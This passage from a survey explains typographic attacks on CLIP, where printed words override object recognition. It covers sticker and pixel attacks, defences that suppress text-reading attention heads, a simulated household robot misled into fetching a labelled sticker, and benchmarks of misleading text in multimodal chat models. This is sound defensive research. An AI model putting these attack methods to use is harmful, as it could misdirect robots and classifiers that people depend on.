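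Lin and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training models on different parts of LAION-2B. Models trained on images whose captions repeat the text in them learned to read well but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other image-text tasks. Such captions are therefore enough to teach a model to read, but a model trained on little else learns poorly what objects look like.

Lin and colleagues found a stronger preference for text in a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B than in OpenAI's, but in *SCAM* OpenAI's encoder is the more vulnerable of the two. Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. Lin and colleagues used words on a blank background, with no object present. An encoder can respond strongly to a word by itself and still give more weight to an object beside it. Comparing raw cosines between models is also risky, because each model learns its own scale.

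### Small pixel changes against written words

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* examined whether a written word determines CLIP's answer or only influences it. Fort pasted images of handwritten class names onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. A sticker reading "BIRD" made CLIP classify a dog as a bird. He then adjusted the image's pixels step by step to raise the probability of another class, in this case "frog". Fewer than 100 steps were usually enough to change the answer again, and the picture looked almost the same as before.

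Stickers and pixel changes could repeatedly override each other, and CLIP's answer tended to follow whichever Fort had applied last. In one series, CLIP labeled an image of a cat as a truck after Fort added a sticker, as a dog after pixel changes, as a truck again after another sticker, and so on.

He also limited which pixels could change. In one example, a bird with a "DEER" sticker became an automobile with 98% probability when he could change the whole picture, and with 96% when he left the sticker alone. When he could change only the sticker, changes of the same size often failed. Fort suggests this may be because the sticker covers a small area. These are individual examples without success rates, but they show that a word is one of several influences on the embedding, which agrees with the sum in the worked example. Unlike the sticker attack, the pixel attack requires access to the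 model's internal calculations.

In Fort's test, CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly without stickers, and all of them correctly when each had its true class name pasted on it. This strengthens the concern that printed names inflate CLIP's scores on renditions. The effect on ImageNet-R would be much smaller, however, because Fort put stickers on every image and each named exactly one of the ten classes.

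### Drawings, cartoons and toys

All the success rates so far come from natural images, nearly all of them photographs. None of these studies tests the same misleading words on both drawings and photographs of the same objects, so they don't show whether words mislead CLIP more on renditions than on photographs.

The closest test is Noever and Noever's, which used a stylised golf ball. CLIP identified the image correctly without text but wrongly when it had a misleading word on it, even a misspelt one. This shows the attack can work on a drawing, but there was no matching photograph for comparison.

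Written words may affect CLIP's answers more on drawings than on photographs. Lemesle and colleagues found that words changed CLIP's answer more often when its original answer had a low probability, and CLIP is less accurate on sketches than on photographs. Suppose a small note reading "bird" raises the cosine for "bird" by 0.05 and lowers the one for "dog" by 0.01. The cosines below are again invented.

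| Picture | Dog, cat, bird without the note | Dog, cat, bird with the note | Answer with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.27, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 | Dog, 67% |
| Sketch of a dog | 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.25 | Bird, 71% |

Without the note, CLIP gives "dog" about 95% for both pictures, but "dog" is only 0.05 ahead of "bird" for the sketch, compared with 0.07 for the photograph. In this example, CLIP recognizes the written word equally well in both pictures and misclassifies the sketch only because the evidence for the dog is weaker.

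CLIP might also rely more on written words in some kinds of picture than in others. Lin and colleagues found posters, book covers and advertisements among the images that matched their captions best. If captions repeat the text on an illustrated poster more often than the text in a holiday photograph, CLIP could have learned to rely more on writing when a picture looks designed. This is speculation, and the opposite is also possible, because the lines of a busy cartoon might make a word harder to read, as the other letters did in the crossword.

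To test whether written words mislead CLIP more often on renditions than on photographs, researchers could take photographs from ImageNet and renditions of the same 200 classes from ImageNet-R, remove pictures that already contain text, and add the same words at the same size to the rest. Adding nonsense words instead would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture. Researchers could also compare renditions and photographs for which CLIP favored the correct class over the written one by the same margin before the words were added. If the difference between renditions and photographs then disappeared, weaker recognition of the renditions would explain it. If it remained, CLIP would be giving more weight to the words themselves when they appear on renditions.

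## Attempts to stop CLIP from reading labels as objects

A defence against typographic attacks can also help show what causes the error. If researchers change one component and CLIP then classifies the object correctly, that component was probably carrying information about the misleading word. This evidence is weaker when the change involves training, because training can also make one part of a system compensate for a fault in another.

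### Prompts that mention the label

"An apple with a label saying iPod" describes a picture of an apple with an "iPod" note on it more fully than "an apple" or "an iPod" does, and CLIP may well prefer it. That would prove little, because the prompt mentions both things and would also suit a picture of a real iPod next to an apple. A fairer test adds the same words to every candidate prompt. The cosines below are invented, and the scale is 100.

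| Prompt | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An apple. | 0.24 | 2% |
| An iPod. | 0.28 | 98% |
| *With the label mentioned:* | | |
| An apple with a label saying iPod. | 0.31 | 73% |
| An iPod with a label saying iPod. | 0.30 | 27% |

Naming the written word in both sentences can help, as in the tests by Lemesle and colleagues, because the iPod sentence already contained the word and gains less from a second mention. If the extra words added the same vector to both sentences, they would cancel out and "iPod" would still win. Saying only that some word was present hardly helped in those tests, so the person writing the prompts, or a text recognition program, has to read the note first.

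### A learned prefix

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, replaced the hand-written phrase with an invented word that works for any note. The prompt becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog", where [DP] stands for a vector that the text encoder receives as if it were a word. Training adjusts only this vector and leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen.

The training data consists of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, each paired with a copy that has the name of a wrong class printed on it. For a photograph $x$ of class $y$ and its altered copy $\bar x$, the loss is

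$$L = -\log p^{\mathrm{DP}}(y\mid\bar x) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^{\mathrm{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p$ gives the probabilities with ordinary prompts and $p^{\mathrm{DP}}$ gives the probabilities with the prefix. The left-hand term is low when the prefix leads CLIP to the right answer despite the printed word. The other term is meant to keep the answers on unaltered photographs the same, using the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3.

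The defense raised ViT-B/32's average accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5% on three sets of real photographs with misleading notes. One of these sets, RTA-100, was created for the study and has 1,000 images from 100 categories. On ten standard datasets, the defense raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 44.2% when words were added digitally, but lowered it from 61.6% to 60.9% when they were not.

Adding the prefix doesn't change the image embedding. So when the prefix corrects a classification, the embedding already contained information about the object, but the misleading word had more influence on the original result. The experiment can't show where in the image encoder the word began to affect the embedding, because the prefix compensates for the error on the text side.

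The benefit also varies between encoders. In later tests on a small set of everyday objects with sticky notes, accuracy with the prefix ranged from 84.4% for ViT-B/16 to 50.0% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14.

### Separating written from visual concepts

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether CLIP's image encoder alone could match a photograph with an image of its written class name. It chose the right name out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 10.6% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The embedding of a written word therefore shares something with the embedding of what the word means.

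CLIP can also read meaningless text. Given pictures of random letter strings, it found the right string among 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. This suggested that spelling might occupy a removable part of the embedding.

To find the part of CLIP's embeddings that represents written words, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $P$ that maps the 512-number embeddings to shorter ones. They then compared image $x$ with sentence $w_k$ using $\cos(Px, Pw_k)$ instead of $\cos(x, w_k)$. For the "forget to spell" version, training pulled together a photograph, a copy with a word added, and the photograph's class name, and pushed the altered photograph away from the added word. Training for the "learn to spell" version did the reverse. A penalty kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so it could drop directions from the embeddings but not freely distort the rest.

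| Version | Numbers kept | Object accuracy, plain photographs | Object accuracy, photographs with text | Finds the added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 512 | 56.7% | 33.0% | 62.6% |
| Forget to spell | 256 | 50.4% | 40.6% | 0.2% |
| Learn to spell | 64 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 90.3% |

The last column shows how often the model picked the real word printed on a photograph from about 20,000 candidates. With 64 numbers, the model reads better than the original but recognises almost no objects, while with a different set of 256 it recognises most objects but can barely read. A single linear step can therefore largely separate the two abilities, which agrees with the probe results of Hufe and colleagues.

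However, the separation lowered accuracy by 6 points on plain photographs and by 12 points on average over the ten datasets that Azuma and Matsui used. This may be because written words and objects share some directions, as multimodal neurons would imply, so removing the words also removes some information about the objects. But the projection also discards half of the embedding's dimensions, which could lower accuracy even if words and objects shared no directions.

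### Patching the weights

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed PAINT, a defence that fine-tunes the image encoder and then partly undoes the change by averaging the new weights with the original ones. The same kind of averaging is used to repair CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Azuma and Matsui tested PAINT by fine-tuning the encoder on photographs with misleading text and giving the fine-tuned weights a 35% share of the average.

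PAINT raised accuracy on digitally added words to 49.9%, more than the prefix did, but it reached only 55.0% on real notes, 9.5 points below the prefix. Azuma and Matsui infer that their prefix copes better when the appearance of text changes. PAINT's tuned encoder may have learned to ignore printed letters like those it saw in training, but not handwriting.

Of these methods, PAINT reveals the least about the cause of the error, because it can change every weight in the image encoder. Its success shows that some combination of changes helps, but not which layer or unit encoded the word.

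### Switching off the heads that carry text

Dyslexify, the defence by Hufe and colleagues, finds the attention heads that carry written words into the class token and blocks them.

They first used linear probes to measure how well the object and the printed word could be identified from the class token after each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. Attention layers added information about both, and the layers between them tended to reduce what a linear probe could recover. This suggested that a limited number of attention heads in the later layers added the information about the word.

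Dyslexify selects heads as follows:

1. Print text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contain little writing.
2. For each head, compute the share of the class token's attention to image patches that goes to the patches with text. With $a_j(x)$ for the attention to patch $j$ in image $x$, the head's score is

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} a_j(x)}{\sum_{j} a_j(x)}$$

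3. Go through the heads from the highest score down. Set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and measure accuracy on labelled photographs with and without misleading words.
4. Keep the head switched off if accuracy with misleading words rises. Otherwise switch it back on.
5. Stop before ordinary accuracy falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that bring no improvement.

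Dyslexify needs no training, but it does need labelled photographs to choose which attention heads to switch off. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in a ViT-B and between 4.5% and 10.1% of heads in four larger encoders. It blocks only what these heads write to the class token, so they can still pass information between patches.

On RTA-100, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with words printed on them, it rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the unaltered photographs changed by less than 1 point. The largest loss in any of the ordinary tests was 1.7 points, for a ViT-L classifying types of aircraft.

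Hufe and colleagues also varied the influence of the selected heads without switching them off. They set the share of attention that the class token gives to itself, with the rest going to the image patches. Raising this share made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is better evidence that the heads help the attacks succeed than the gain in accuracy alone, because damage to the network is unlikely to explain effects in both directions.

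Turning off the heads recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Printed words lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 66.8%, recovering 73% of the loss. Across the five encoders, it recovered 60% to 73%. Some of the remaining loss must come from text that hides part of the object, and some probably comes from heads that Dyslexify left on.

Hufe and colleagues got better results with a much simpler defence, which blurs any text that a detector finds in the picture. It recovered 79% to 90% of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. The detector has to process every new picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the heads have been chosen. Blurring may still be the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers. It shows that the visible letters cause most of the loss, but reveals nothing else about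 how CLIP works.

### Choosing heads with random directions

An attention head can attend to a note without passing on the note's text. Dyslexify's score can't detect this because it measures only attention. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore also accounts for the information the head takes from each image patch.

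Inside a head, every patch $j$ supplies a vector $v_j$, and the head's output $o$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. The method picks a random direction $u$ and asks how the output along $u$ would change if the head paid slightly more attention to patch $j$. The answer, which follows from differentiating the softmax, is

$$g_j = a_j\,(v_j\cdot u - o\cdot u), \qquad o = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

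Suppose the class token gives 60% of its attention to a patch with text, 20% to a patch with a cat and 20% to itself, and that their vectors have lengths of 2, 1 and 0 along $u$. The output along $u$ is then $0.6\times2 + 0.2\times1 = 1.4$. The text patch has $g = 0.6\times(2-1.4) = 0.36$ and the cat patch has $g = 0.2\times(1-1.4) = -0.08$. If all three vectors had the same length along $u$, every $g_j$ would be zero, even though the text received most of the attention.

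A head's score compares the positive values of $g_j$ on text patches with those on other patches. It ranges from 0 to 1 and averages over many images and random directions, with 16 directions per head dimension. Heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean count as text-reading heads. The search covers the last fifth of the layers and uses 1,280 unlabelled photographs with text added at known places. It takes under a minute on one graphics processor.

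It may seem odd that random directions work, since most of them have no meaning. Liu and colleagues compare the method to a lottery in which a few of the directions happen to line up with a concept. A simpler explanation may be enough. Averaged over random directions, the positive part of $g_j$ is proportional to

$$a_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert$$

so the score roughly measures attention multiplied by how much a patch's content differs from the head's overall output. No direction has to match a concept for that. This would also explain why repeating the selection with other random directions changed accuracy on RTA-100 by only a fraction of a point.

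Having chosen the heads, Liu and colleagues use the shift of attention that Hufe and colleagues had tested. Writing $a_0$ for the attention that the class token gives to itself, the new values are

$$a_0' = \alpha, \qquad a_j' = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k\ge1} a_k}\quad\text{for each patch } j$$

In the example, $\alpha = 0.6$ would leave 30% for the text and 10% for the cat. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the selected heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token.

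Suppressing selected attention heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 71.7%, averaged over five vision transformers trained on LAION-2B, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. In ViT-H/14, suppressing 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Suppressing only the four highest-scoring heads raised it to 66.5%, more than half of that improvement, which is strong evidence that a few heads carry much of the information about the misleading word.

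### A dictionary for each head

The same team developed a way to find these heads without adding text to any picture, described in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They train a sparse dictionary for every head in the last fifth of the layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, each dictionary describes its head's output with a small number of active features. Each feature belongs to one head, whereas earlier dictionaries often covered all the heads of a layer together, so one feature could mix the contributions of several heads. A shared decoder combines the features to predict the whole attention layer's output. They train on ImageNet's photographs without the labels.

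Two scores then identify text-reading heads. The *Clarity Score* collects the $N$ pictures that activate a feature most and computes the average cosine between their CLIP embeddings $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} x_i\cdot x_j$$

A feature scores high if the pictures it responds to resemble one another, as with a feature for Siamese cats. A feature for lettering scores low because it responds to product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little else in common. A head counts as text-reading if the average score of its features is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

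The *Text Attribution Score* works like the score with random directions, but uses the dictionary's directions instead. It needs pictures with text added in known places, and a small sample of simulated attacks to set the threshold. In the late layers, heads with a low Clarity Score tended to have a high Text Attribution Score, although the two scores measure different things.

The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 46.9%", meaning percentage points, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. This improvement is the largest of 20 results from five encoders and four test sets. It comes from ViT-H/14 on the set of photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had made, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2% (the figures are rounded). The smallest improvement, 6.4 points for ViT-L/14 on a set of 110 photographs, has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Averaged over the encoders,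 the gains on the four sets are between 15 and 37 points.

The 1% figure is also an average. With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.0 point on average but by 3.3 points for ViT-bigG/14. With heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score, it fell by 0.4 points on average and by at most 0.7.

To check whether suppressing any group of late heads would help, Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random groups of the same size for each encoder. On ImageNet photographs with misleading text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, compared with gains of 13 to 23 for the heads with low Clarity Scores. Suppressing random groups also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 to 12 points. Only the selected heads helped reliably with little loss on ordinary photographs, though some random groups did well, and the best one for ViT-bigG/14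 came within 0.2 points of the selected heads.

In other checks, scrambled letter shapes produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words did, so the selected heads seem to respond to the look of writing rather than to readable words. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border around the image gave a fairly similar ranking, which suggests some of its "text-reading" heads respond to anything near the edge.

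The Clarity Score became almost useless when the scoring pictures contained only five different words. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures with the same word on them, so a feature for lettering looked like a feature for a single kind of object. Embedding the same pictures with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, solved the problem.

Separate dictionaries were unnecessary for the Text Attribution Score. One dictionary for all heads in a layer ranked the heads about as well, and so did a method with no dictionary. The separate dictionaries matter mainly for the Clarity Score, which was much less accurate without them.

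### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

Suppressing CLIP's text-reading heads doesn't help it classify a picture that contains no writing. Hufe and colleagues noticed that the most text-sensitive head in ViT-B gives more attention to the image patches when a picture contains text. This head's activity alone could distinguish pictures with and without printed words fairly well, and many of the apparent mistakes were ordinary photographs with a watermark or copyright notice.

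Liu and colleagues turn this into a switch. They measure the length $\varphi$ of the vector that each selected head adds to the class token, and compute its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over text-free pictures. For a new picture, they suppress the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

If $\mu$ were 4 and $\sigma$ and $\theta$ were both 1, a head that adds a vector of length 4.6 would work as usual, but one that adds a vector of length 5.8 would not. The threshold $\theta$ differs between encoders, and the team chose it using half of a set of labelled pictures with misleading text, so this version now needs labels.

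With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, the switch reduced the average loss on ordinary photographs from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss for ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 to 0.4. It also weakened the protection. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8% on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, and by up to 2.5 points on the other three sets. Misleading and harmless notes both make the head more active, so the switch responds to both and would still suppress reading on a book cover.

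### Comparing the defences

The table combines two sets of tests. The ViT-B/32 results are averaged over three sets of real photographs with notes, and the losses over ten ordinary datasets. The results for five encoders come from RTA-100, and their losses were measured on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Gains and losses are in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Encoders | Gain | Loss |
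|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | One word vector in the prompts | Training of that vector on labelled photographs | ViT-B/32 | 17.7 | 0.6 |
| Learned projection | Image and text embeddings | Training of one matrix | ViT-B/32 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| Patching (PAINT) | Weights of the image encoder | Fine-tuning of the encoder | ViT-B/32 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Learned prefix | As above | As above | Five | 8.5 | 0.1 |
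| Dyslexify | What some heads write to the class token | No training, but labelled photographs | Five | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Random directions | Attention in some late heads | No training, 1,280 photographs with added text | Five | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| Head dictionaries, Clarity Score | Attention in some late heads | Training of dictionaries on unlabelled photographs | Five | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| Head dictionaries, Text Attribution Score | Attention in some late heads | The same, plus simulated attacks | Five | 15.7 | 0.4 |
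| Clarity Score with activity switch | The same heads, when unusually active | The same dictionaries, plus a labelled set for the threshold | Five | 12.6 | 0.2 |

The table omits prompts that name the printed word because Lemesle and colleagues counted changed answers instead of measuring accuracy.

Dyslexify's 11.0 comes from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. Its own paper reports gains that average 13.5 points on RTA-100, still less than the gains from the two newer ways of choosing heads. Of those two, the method with random directions takes less compute and did at least as well on this test as the one with trained dictionaries. Their gains on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues are harder to compare because the two papers report different starting accuracies for the same encoder, such as 46.1% and 39.4% for ViT-H/14.

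None of these tests lets an attacker adapt to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that attackers can't adapt to Dyslexify in the usual way, because they can't optimise the choice of word in small steps. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as OpenAI's researchers searched class names for effective words. Liu and colleagues name extreme warping, unusual handwriting and very low contrast as plausible ways around their own defence.

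### Does suppressing reading affect sketches and cartoons?

If CLIP recognised drawings through the same components that make it confuse words with objects, blocking those components should lower accuracy on drawings. None of the three studies that suppress attention heads reports results on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Their tests of ordinary accuracy use photographs of everyday objects, food, aircraft and, in one case, skin. The ten datasets used for the prefix results don't include a set of renditions either.

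Heads that carry a misleading word into the class token seem to do little for recognising photographed objects, since suppressing them reduces accuracy on photographs so little. This is compatible with multimodal neurons. A neuron for dogs may be active both at patches that show a dog and at patches that spell "dog", and different heads may carry its output from each. Blocking the heads that carry output from the text patches would then correct the error and preserve the neuron's contribution to recognising photographs and drawings.

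Line drawings could be an exception. The selected heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to words, so they may respond to any dark strokes on a light background, which make up nearly all of a pencil sketch. If so, suppressing these heads would reduce accuracy more on sketches than on photographs or plush toys.

Researchers could test this with existing models and test sets. They could suppress the selected heads and compare the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R with the drop on photographs of the same 200 classes, then suppress random groups of late heads as a control. They would first have to remove renditions that contain writing, since CLIP may classify some of those by reading the label. A drop in accuracy on text-free drawings would be evidence that the selected heads help CLIP recognize drawings as well as read words. If accuracy stayed the same, information about drawings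 and written words would probably reach the class token through different heads, though the two could still share neurons earlier in the network.

### The cost of not reading

Reading text in images is often useful, for example when searching for a product by the name on its packaging. Hufe and colleagues measured how Dyslexify affects this ability using IIIT5K, a collection of word images for which the model has to choose the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for their largest encoder. They advise against using the altered models for tasks that need text recognition. The remaining accuracy shows that much information about words still reaches the class token.

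Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their dictionary method harms CLIP's performance on tasks that require reading text, though they expect some harm because the method suppresses reading on purpose. A loss of 1 point on ImageNet photographs is weak evidence of the size of that harm, because classifying those photographs rarely depends on text.

The learned prefix avoids the problem because it doesn't change the image encoder. A user can classify objects with the prefix and search for words without it, using the same precomputed image embeddings. Patching and head suppression change the embeddings, so anyone who needs both abilities has to keep two sets.

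This trade-off is easier to accept for tasks that require little reading. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. On one set of pictures, adding misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the selected heads switched off, accuracy was 81.4% on the pictures with text and 84.4% on those without.

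## Errors in robots and multimodal chat models built on CLIP

Tests of CLIP as a classifier end with a label, but in larger systems other components use the output of its encoders. A robot can use the similarity between a picture and a phrase to decide what to pick up. A multimodal chat model passes the image encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer. These later components might correct an encoder's error or pass it on.

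### A simulated household robot

Robotic systems such as EmbCLIP, TidyBot and CLIPort use CLIP, which lets a robot look for objects that its builders never trained it to recognise. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether a printed label can make such a robot fetch the wrong thing. They ran all their trials in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes.

The robot's task was to find a named object, such as a cup, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. Its software works as follows:

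1. An object detector called DETIC outlines the objects in the camera image.
2. CLIP compares a crop around each object with the name of the goal.
3. If the best match has a cosine above 0.28, the software marks that object as the goal in a 3D map of the home.
4. The robot drives to the marked position, picks up what is there and carries it to the destination.

With $x_j$ for the embedding of crop $j$ and $t$ for the embedded name, the robot chooses the crop

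$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, x_j\cdot t, \quad\text{provided that}\quad x_{j^*}\cdot t > 0.28$$

Here the model chooses which of many image crops best matches one sentence, whereas ordinary zero-shot classification compares one image with many sentences. Without stickers, the goal object's cosine similarity to the sentence was between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects' was between 0.17 and 0.25. A written name can therefore change the choice by raising a crop's similarity by only a few hundredths.

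In each trial, Iranmanesh and Liu left the goal object in its usual place and put a sticker with its name on the robot's expected route, closer to the start. They chose positions where the robot would see the sticker well, which made the attack more likely to succeed.

Iranmanesh and Liu used the HomeRobot benchmark, which has 1,199 trials. Even without stickers, the robot failed most of them, and in 860 it never found the object. They kept only the 59 trials in which it had at least carried an object to the destination. It had completed 10 of these, and in the other 49 it had failed only at putting the object down.

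With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials (68%). In 7 of those 40, it also delivered the wrong thing. In the other 33, it carried it to the destination but failed to put it down, as had also happened without the sticker. The error therefore affected the robot's actions in simulation. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough and doesn't model contact, so the trials can't show whether a real gripper could lift a sticker off a table.

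In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot wrongly fetched the sticker with the requested object's name on it. In the other three, it fetched a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the crop around the knife included some of the writing.

The errors persisted because the robot kept them in its map. In several trials it marked the sticker early, explored for a few seconds and then came back for it. Iranmanesh and Liu recommend classifying the object again just before the robot picks it up. In their trials, however, the sticker was still in view then, so CLIP might well have accepted it again. They also suggest distrusting crops that contain printed text, which addresses the cause more directly.

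The 68% applies to a robot that the researchers modified by adding CLIP, to represent other designs. The standard HomeRobot software uses DETIC alone, and the paper states that writing does not mislead it. It also reports that writing misled EmbCLIP, an existing system that navigates to objects but does not pick them up.

### How a chat model receives a picture

Many chat models that accept pictures consist of a vision transformer, a small network that converts its output, and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns a picture into 576 vectors in a 24-by-24 grid and inserts them into the user's question as if they were words.

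CLIP's own classifier uses only the class token, but the language model receives a separate vector for each patch of the picture. It could therefore use position to tell a note from the object beside it, although attention heads in the encoder have already moved some information between patches.

LLaVA's image encoder processes the picture without the question, so its output is the same whether the user wants the writing in the picture read or ignored. Only the language model receives both the encoder's output and the question. *SCAM* reports that LLaVA models share their encoders' weakness to misleading words, but that larger language models reduce it.

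### Questions that require reading or ignoring text

A chat model that ignored all writing would resist typographic attacks but could not read a road sign. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues created RIO-Bench (*Read or Ignore?*, 2025) to test both resistance to attacks and reading ability on the same scenes. Its validation set has 3,166 photographs of everyday scenes containing text. Each comes with a question about the text, such as what a sign says, and another about which of four objects is present.

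They then made copies of each photograph with a misleading word added. For the object question, the word is one of the three wrong options. For the writing question, it is a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where a sign says "Stop". The added words don't cover the original text, so the photographs still contain the information a model needs to answer correctly.

The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice object question and the writing question. "Describe first" is a prompt for a detailed visual description of the picture before the answer.

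| Model | Object, no added word | Object, misleading word | The same, describe first | Writing, no added word | The same, describe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 71.4% | 49.5% | 46.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 84.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 73.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
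| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 57.6% | 72.3% | 71.1% |

A misleading word lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points on the object question but by only 4 to 9 points on the writing question.

Added words reduced accuracy more when they were close in meaning to the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of object questions correctly when the added word was distantly related to the object, and 58.0% when it named a similar object. Lemesle and colleagues had found no such effect in CLIP. In RIO-Bench, however, the added word is always one of the options, and a model may be more likely to choose a similar object by mistake even without the added word.

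In 2026, Liu and colleagues, who proposed the random-directions defence, tested seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. With misleading words, the models' average accuracy on the object question ranged from 44% to 70%. Larger models were not consistently more accurate. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% with 8 billion parameters and 53.1% with 14 billion, while the larger of two Gemma models did better than the smaller one.

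Suppressing text-reading heads in these models' image encoders raised average accuracy by at most 1.7 points, a small fraction of the gain in zero-shot classification. The gain was possibly smaller because many of these models have no class token, so Liu and colleagues chose heads using the vector of the top-left patch instead and may have missed some that matter. The language model may also get information about the word in the image from patches that the suppressed heads don't affect.

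### Asking the model to look first

The describe-first prompt comes from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024). When Waseda and colleagues tested it on object questions with misleading words, it raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points for four of the six models. It lowered accuracy for the other two, including Qwen3-VL, the newest of the six. Even the best result was 14 points below the same model's accuracy without the added word.

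The prompt also lowered accuracy on the writing question for five of the six models, as might be expected, since it directs the model to colours, shapes and composition. The prompt can also fail on object questions if the description already mentions the object named by the misleading word, because the final answer builds on that description.

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested a prompt that instructs the model to inspect suspicious text or logos before answering. Across several sets of misleading pictures, the prompt raised overall accuracy by 2 to 12 points for three models and lowered it by 0.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

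Their results also show how much the score depends on the test. The table gives accuracy on three tests with misleading text. *SCAM* uses handwritten notes, SceneTAP uses software to compose text that fits the scene, and a method from *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) uses a chat model to invent the text.

| Model | Handwritten notes | Text that fits the scene | Self-generated text | Self-generated text, inspected first | Self-generated text, replaced |
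|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 76.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini was almost unaffected by the handwritten notes but wrong on nearly half of the pictures with self-generated text. Some of those questions may be hard even without the text, but the last column, which gives results with a defence called QuISE, shows that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the text. QuISE finds text likely to influence the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer to the original picture.

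In a separate experiment on 600 pictures, Lu and colleagues tested whether the errors come from the text's appearance or its meaning. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy with the misleading text. Blurring, tilting or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised accuracy to only 64.6% on average. Removing the text or its meaning, for example by replacing it with nonsense, raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on the original pictures. The mere presence of letters therefore explains little of the effect.

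Replacing text can also lower a model's scores on questions that require reading. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score on two sets of such questions.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models, but with misleading spoken labels added to the sound track. When the speech named a wrong object, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed it on 0.15% of questions about the picture and 1.67% of questions about the sound. The models followed the speech far more often on another benchmark, where the speech stated one of the answer options. RIO-Bench's misleading words are also answer options, so its scores may overstate how often a stray word would change an answer to an open question.

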